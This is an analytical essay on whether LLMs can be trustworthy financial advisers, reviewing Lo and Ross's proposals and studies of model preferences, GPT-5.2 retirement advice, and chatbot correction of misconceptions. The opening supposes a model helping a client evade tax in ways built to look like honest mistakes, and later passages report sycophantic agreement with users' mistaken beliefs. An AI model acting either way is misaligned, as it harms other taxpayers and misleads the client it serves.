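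A model can learn from the lawsuits what courts have punished. It can learn much less from them about conduct that is legal but shabby, or about fraud nobody caught. The lawsuits also show how to cheat, as Lo and Ross recognise in an example about tax.

Suppose a client asks an LLM for the plan with the lowest tax bill that obeys every letter of the law. Few people would object. Now suppose the client drops the condition about the law and instead requires a less than 1% chance of an audit, a less than 1% chance that an auditor would notice anything improper, and a penalty under $1,000 if one did. The chance of getting caught is then less than 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the expected penalty is less than ten cents, so a client who thought only about money would have almost no reason to stay honest.

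US law generally sets the civil penalty at 75% of the unpaid tax for fraud and 20% for carelessness, so the $1,000 limit would push the model towards evasion that looks like an honest mistake. That would require knowledge of what attracts auditors and what they look for. An honest planner needs the same knowledge to keep a client out of trouble, so developers can't remove it without making the model worse at legitimate work.

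The example also shows that trust involves more than the principal-agent problem. The tax-evading model acts entirely in its client's interest but harms other taxpayers. A trustworthy adviser must sometimes refuse the client, so aligning a model with the investor's wishes is not enough. Lo and Ross hope that tax authorities will respond by using their own LLMs to audit returns. Better audits would raise the two probabilities but would not make the adviser honest.

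### The proposed remedies

The most ambitious remedy draws on Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, which explains financial markets through competition, innovation and natural selection among different kinds of investor. Its mathematical basis is a model by Thomas Brennan and Lo, in which individuals live for one period, choose once between two options and leave a random number of offspring.

Suppose, for example, that birds can nest in a valley or on a hill. In a dry year, each valley nest produces three chicks and each hill nest produces none. In a wet year, the reverse happens. The parents die after breeding. Three years in four are dry, so each bird has better odds in the valley, but a population that always nests there dies out in the first wet year. If a fraction f nests in the valley, the population multiplies by 3f in a dry year and 3(1 − f) in a wet one. Over three dry years and one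 wet year, it grows by a factor of 81f³(1 − f), which is largest, at about 8.5, when f is three-quarters. Natural selection therefore favours the mixed behaviour, even though a quarter of the birds take the worse odds each year.

Lo and Ross suggest treating versions of an LLM as the individuals and using feedback to select which survive. They call this the missing ingredient in LLMs, although developers already use human feedback to train chatbots. They also don't say what would count as offspring. Selecting the versions that please clients will favour flattery. Selecting those with the highest returns will favour luck and risk-taking, and the true results of retirement advice take decades to arrive. Selection can also preserve a group by sacrificing some of its members, as with the birds, whereas an adviser owes a duty to each client. Nobody can test the proposal until somebody specifies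 a measure of fitness.

The second remedy is to give LLMs a utility function, a formula for comparing choices by assigning a number to each outcome. If a client's utility is the logarithm of wealth, an even chance of ending up with $100,000 or $20,000 is worth the same as a guaranteed $44,700 or so, and the client should prefer a guaranteed $50,000. Researchers can easily test whether a model follows a utility function by offering it many choices like this and checking whether one formula fits them all.

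However, Lo and Ross want the function to reflect compassion, envy and regret as well, but give no formula for those. They also do not make clear whether the function should describe the client's preferences or the model's own. A model with its own preferences would be an agent whose interests might differ from the client's, which is the problem they set out to solve.

They also propose specialised structures to produce analogues of empathy, much as particular brain areas handle particular functions. They doubt that such behaviour will appear through scale alone. The Anthropic study weakens this argument, since Claude developed its emotion patterns through ordinary training. In Vereckey's 2024 article, Lo describes a more testable version, in which an adviser should match a client's tone when it is neutral or slightly positive, but lean the other way when the client is wildly optimistic or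 pessimistic. Researchers could score replies against that rule without first agreeing on what empathy is.

Lo and Ross specify humility better than their other remedies. They want a model to gather the relevant facts before it advises, recognise the limits of its knowledge, pass ethically doubtful cases to a human, and give the same advice to two clients who differ only in gender. These behaviours are all fairly easy to test by counting the questions a model asks, comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right, or changing a single word in a client's profile. According to Moneywise, Lo told CNBC that an LLM always gives an answer that sounds authoritative, even when it isn't.

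Giving a model a checking tool does not ensure that it will act on the results. When Rao and colleagues gave their link checker to GPT-5-nano, a small model, it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. GPT-5.1 used the same tool to cut its rate of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%.

### Knight Capital and financial stability

Lo and Ross's last argument is that software speeds up mistakes and makes them larger. The fault at Knight Capital came from an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had not used since 2003 but had never fully deleted. According to the SEC, a technician failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers, and new orders set off the old function there. The function kept sending orders without checking whether they had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more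 than four million trades in about 45 minutes. It could not cancel most of them and had to sell at market prices, which produced the $457.6 million loss. Its share price fell by about 70%.

Knight itself bore most of the damage, and an ordinary investor with a chatbot could not easily repeat it. Knight traded its own capital and had direct access to the exchanges, whereas a retail broker normally rejects orders that a customer can't pay for.

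The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a closer precedent for a threat to the whole market. One large automated sale of share-index futures set off selling by other traders' programs, and US share prices fell several per cent within minutes. Most of the fall reversed within the hour, so even this crash did little lasting damage.

LLMs could also cause trouble if many people asked the same few models for advice and got the same answer on the same day. The advisers Lo and Ross count managed $114.1 trillion in 2022. If the owners of just 1% of that money followed a model's advice to move a tenth of their share into cash, they would sell about $114 billion of assets, compared with Knight's roughly $7 billion of unwanted positions. This could happen without any software malfunctioning, so a firm's checks for faulty orders would not stop it.

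## Experiments with models as decision-makers and advisers

Lo and Ross want to give LLMs a utility function. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross and colleagues tested how models already choose by having nine of them play three games that economists use to measure people's preferences. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMa 2. All are long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the method works on any model.

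### Dividing money, gambling and waiting

Ross and colleagues put each question to each model 100 times and compared the answers with those of people in classic studies from the 1990s. A model first had to pass a test of basic skills, such as working out how much each player would receive. Six models passed the test for questions about dividing money, three passed for those about waiting, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed for those about gambling.

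In the first game, known as the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it that way. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Ross and colleagues described the choices with a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A player who receives x while the other player receives y has the utility

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

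Here α measures envy, the dislike of getting less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of getting more. A responder who accepts $4 of $10 ends up $2 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 4 − 2α. Refusing is worth 0, so the responder accepts if α is below 2. An offer of $2 is worth 2 − 6α, which is positive only if α is below one-third. The lowest offer a player accepts therefore shows how strong that player's envy is.

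Most of the models accepted lower offers than people usually do, which means weaker envy. The exception was LLaMa 2 13B, which refused every offer. Ross and colleagues describe the models' guilt as close to the human level in the text of the paper, but as higher in a chart caption. Neither statement deserves much weight, because they calculated guilt as one minus the share of the money that a model offered, so a more generous model gets a lower score when it should get a higher one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave away 62% on average, scores 0.38, while GPT-4, which gave away 46%, scores 0.54. The offers themselves are more informative. They averaged between 46% and 62%, while people typically offer 40% to 50%.

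In the gambling game, a model chose between a gamble and each of a series of guaranteed amounts. The amount at which it switched from one to the other showed how much it valued the gamble. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and they feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo weighed the probabilities of gains accurately and were less averse to losses than people are, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do. The sample prompt states the gamble's average payoff, so a model could appear rational by copying that figure.

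The waiting game offers a choice between some money now and $1,000 later. The formula U = x/(1 + kd) gives the present value of x dollars received after d years, and a higher discount factor k means more impatience. If $500 now is worth as much to someone as $1,000 in five years, then 1,000/(1 + 5k) = 500, so k is 0.2. Someone this impatient would turn down an investment that grew by 14% a year, because $500 must grow by almost 15% a year to double in five years. All three models that passed the competence test were more impatient than the human benchmark. An adviser with the same preferences would tell clients to save too little.

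GPT-4's preferences also changed when it gave advice instead of choosing for itself. It recommended less loss aversion to older people than to teenagers. This is odd, since people near retirement have less time to recover from a loss. Telling it to be risk-averse had little effect, while showing it one worked example changed its choices, but showing it two confused it.

### Slightly newer models

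In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions from psychology. The draft is from January 2026, but the newest models they tested, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are from 2024.

Six of the questions were about preferences, and one of these had two parts. In the first part, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing more. In the second, a person who has received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both choices are between ending up with a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second, so the wording changes their decision.

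On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models made more of these human mistakes. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, larger and more advanced models made fewer mistakes. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power make it better at statistics.

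The questions are famous, so the models' training data may have included both the questions and the usual answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar patterns appeared in tasks with new material. When models forecast a randomly generated series one step ahead, the large ones estimated fairly accurately how long a movement would last, while the small ones overestimated it, as people do. When forecasting five steps ahead, the large models overestimated it too.

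Bini and colleagues found the mistakes difficult to correct. An instruction to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points. Adding a summary of the best-known human errors and a warning to avoid them lowered that share by about 29 points on the three questions where they tried it. Developers should test whether such warnings make a robo-adviser more rational before relying on them.

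### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

A model's choices in a game may differ from the advice it gives a client. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied advice from GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model when they ran their analysis. They recruited about 1,000 US adults online and asked each to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The messages were short. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

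The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22, when they had no savings, to age 89. For each simulated year, a program picked messages from a real person of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the numbers with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in at most 200 words, and a smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew that year's pay rises, job losses and market returns at random and carried the new balances into the next year.

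In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asked how to start investing. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, low-cost index funds and saving 15% to 30% of income, but added that even $50 to $200 a month would be fine. The smaller model took the midpoint of the percentage range and recorded savings of $6,633 a year. A real 22-year-old might well have chosen $50 a month, or $600 a year. The results therefore depend partly on how the smaller model interpreted the advice.

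Choukhmane and colleagues compared the simulated lives with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save while working and spend in retirement. The advice did well on the main points. More than 99% of the simulated people owned stocks at some point, nearly all through diversified funds, whereas a third of the people surveyed owned none. The simulated people held a smaller fraction of their wealth in stocks as they aged past 45, as the theory recommends. At every age, more than a fifth of those surveyed had under $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone who followed the advice had a substantial buffer by 30. By 65 they typically had over $1 million.

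The advice was worse on finer points. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and most retirement withdrawals followed the popular rule of taking no more than 4% a year, so the simulated people died with a lot of unspent money. When they lost their jobs, their spending fell by about half along with their income, even if they had savings to draw on, whereas in the theoretical model spending hardly falls. GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means selling some shares after a rise to keep the planned mix.

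The theoretical model reproduces this advice only if the person in it gives next year's spending about 4% more weight than this year's, which is the opposite of the impatience in the waiting game. The two studies used different language models and different tasks, but the contrast is a good reason not to predict a language model's advice from how it plays games.

Part of the problem came from how the question was asked. Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, which listed all of the person's finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for professional advice based on economic theory. With this prompt, spending held up better after a job loss and far fewer retirees stuck to the 4% rule, but rebalancing did not improve.

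The researchers then ran the simulation separately with each group's messages. Everyone faced the same incomes and market returns, so the gaps between groups came from the messages and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

| Messages written by | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy | 4.1% lower than with high literacy | Less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | 5.7% lower than for those who had | Less saving |
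| Women | 4.1% lower than for men | Less in shares |

Choukhmane and colleagues summarise these as gaps of 4% to 5% in retirement wealth. To find the cause of the gender gap, they randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not mention gender. With the same label, messages written by women led to a risky-asset share 0.92 percentage points lower than messages written by men. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who had written the message. Lo and Ross want a model to give the same advice to two clients who differ only in gender, and GPT-5.2 narrowly fails that test. Even if it passed, the larger part of the gap would remain because men and women asked different questions.

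The simulated people followed every recommendation for the rest of their lives. Real clients sell in a panic, lose interest or ignore advice they dislike, and nobody has yet shown how many would follow GPT-5.2's advice. Real clients can also ask follow-up questions, which might close some of the gaps between groups, or widen them if confident clients ask better questions. The study provides strong evidence that a general chatbot's advice is mostly sensible, but it provides no evidence that the advice makes people richer.

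### Correcting a client's mistaken beliefs

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's beliefs. Participants rated ten statements from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). All ten were common misconceptions, for example about predicting markets from past performance, but participants were not told this. Each participant then talked with GPT-4o about the misconception they believed most firmly. The researchers had instructed the model to correct it and provided arguments from finance professors.

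The first of three experiments had 239 people in its final sample. Their belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than their belief in a neutral statement they had also discussed. They moved towards having no opinion, and few came to disagree outright. The change was still there ten days later among those who returned.

The second experiment varied the chatbot's instructions. People whose chatbot tried to correct them moved by about 49 points compared with people who did an unrelated task. A chatbot told only to discuss the belief produced no average correction, and 27.6% of the people who used it became surer of their mistake by at least five points, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Ross and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked GPT-4o to rate the statements itself. Its answers varied between attempts, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions.

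Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the groups differed in length of contact as well as in instructions. The researchers also removed people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from that chatbot's group, which lost 24% of its members while the others lost 1% to 5%. Even if everyone removed had changed no more than the people who did the unrelated task, the effect would still be about 37 points, so the correction is probably real, though it is less certain that the instructions alone explain it.

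In the third experiment, arguments pitched below a person's level of financial knowledge were much less effective than arguments pitched at that level, with a difference of about 29 points. Arguments pitched above it did no measurable harm.

As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, these results measure what people say they believe. Someone may stop agreeing that past winners will keep winning and still buy last year's best fund. According to Zaino (2026), in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Eric So, the study's second author, attributes the weak effect of ordinary chatbots partly to sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users. This seems compatible with GPT-5.2's sensible advice because the tasks differ. Asking what to do with savings invites a recommendation, while explaining a belief gives the model something to agree with.

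Zaino also describes research by So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang on what people are willing to tell an adviser. Participants thought human advisers were more competent, but embarrassment made them reluctant to tell a person about things such as frivolous spending. A chatbot may get better information if clients are more open with it.

### How many people ask AI about money

TD Bank's *Artificial Intelligence at the Consumer Inflection Point* (2026) reported that the share of Americans using AI to help manage their finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year. This is the most widely repeated figure, and MIT CSAIL and Zaino both cite it. It comes from an online survey of 2,504 adults in February 2026, in which use ranged from 77% of the youngest generation surveyed to 30% of baby boomers.

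The 55% is plausible, but the rise from 10% is not. In its previous report, TD Bank (2025) said that 61% of millennials already used AI to manage their finances. Millennials made up 28% of the 2026 sample. If their share was similar in 2025, they alone would have brought the total to about 17%. The 10% must come from a narrower question. The bank also changed pollsters, from Ipsos in 2025 to Big Village in 2026.

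Other surveys suggest that use was already common. Fore's *Can AI replace financial advisors?* reports an October 2024 finding by the credit-reporting company Experian that 47% of Americans had used AI for help with their finances or considered doing so. Choukhmane and colleagues found that 48% of the people they surveyed had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. All of these people answered online, so the figures probably overstate use in the whole population. "Help" can also mean anything from drawing up a budget to choosing a pension plan. Only 18% of TD Bank's respondents would trust AI to make financial recommendations on its own.

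### Lo's changing view

In conference slides from June 2024, Ross answered "Not yet" to the question of whether LLMs could be trusted retirement advisers. One reason was that the models struggled with advisers' certification exams unless they could consult outside databases and tools. In 2025 Lo told Fore that it was "quite dangerous" to seek almost any kind of advice from AI, whether legal, financial or medical. Fore also reported Lo's concern that many systems lacked expertise in the field.

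GPT-5.2 changed Lo's mind about much of this. In the talk Vereckey reported, he said the model was close to tailoring advice to the individual, if not already doing so. By April 2026 he was telling CNBC that AI "clearly" had the financial expertise, according to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*. But he said it lacked fiduciary duty, because a model cannot suffer the consequences of a mistake as a human adviser can. In June, Lo still answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether LLMs "have our back", MIT CSAIL reported. He added that letting an AI agent invest on its own would be a bad mistake for now.

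"Expertise" here means something like the ability to explain. Lo told a Harvard alumni audience that LLMs are good at explaining the logic of diversification and comparing scenarios, but weak at exact tax planning and even percentages. The complaint about percentages will probably become outdated first, since a model that can run a calculator doesn't need to guess digits. Lo presented these judgements as personal experience, but they fit the GPT-5.2 simulation fairly well, where the model's general principles were sound but it handled a job loss poorly.

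Lo advises users to describe their goals and finances in detail, tell the model to act as a fiduciary adviser, and ask what it is unsure of and what information it lacks. Choukhmane and colleagues got better results with their detailed prompt, which supports this advice. However, anyone who can write such a prompt already knows a good deal about finance.

Lo expects AI to support or handle about 80% of advisers' work, mostly routine questions and standard planning, and to leave human advisers the cases that need judgement and personal trust. Lo and Ross also hope to release a free AI adviser that meets fiduciary standards, for people with too little money to interest financial firms. In the misconceptions experiment, people with less financial knowledge found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. This suggests that such an adviser could do a lot of good, but a chatbot built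 to sell them something would have the same advantage.
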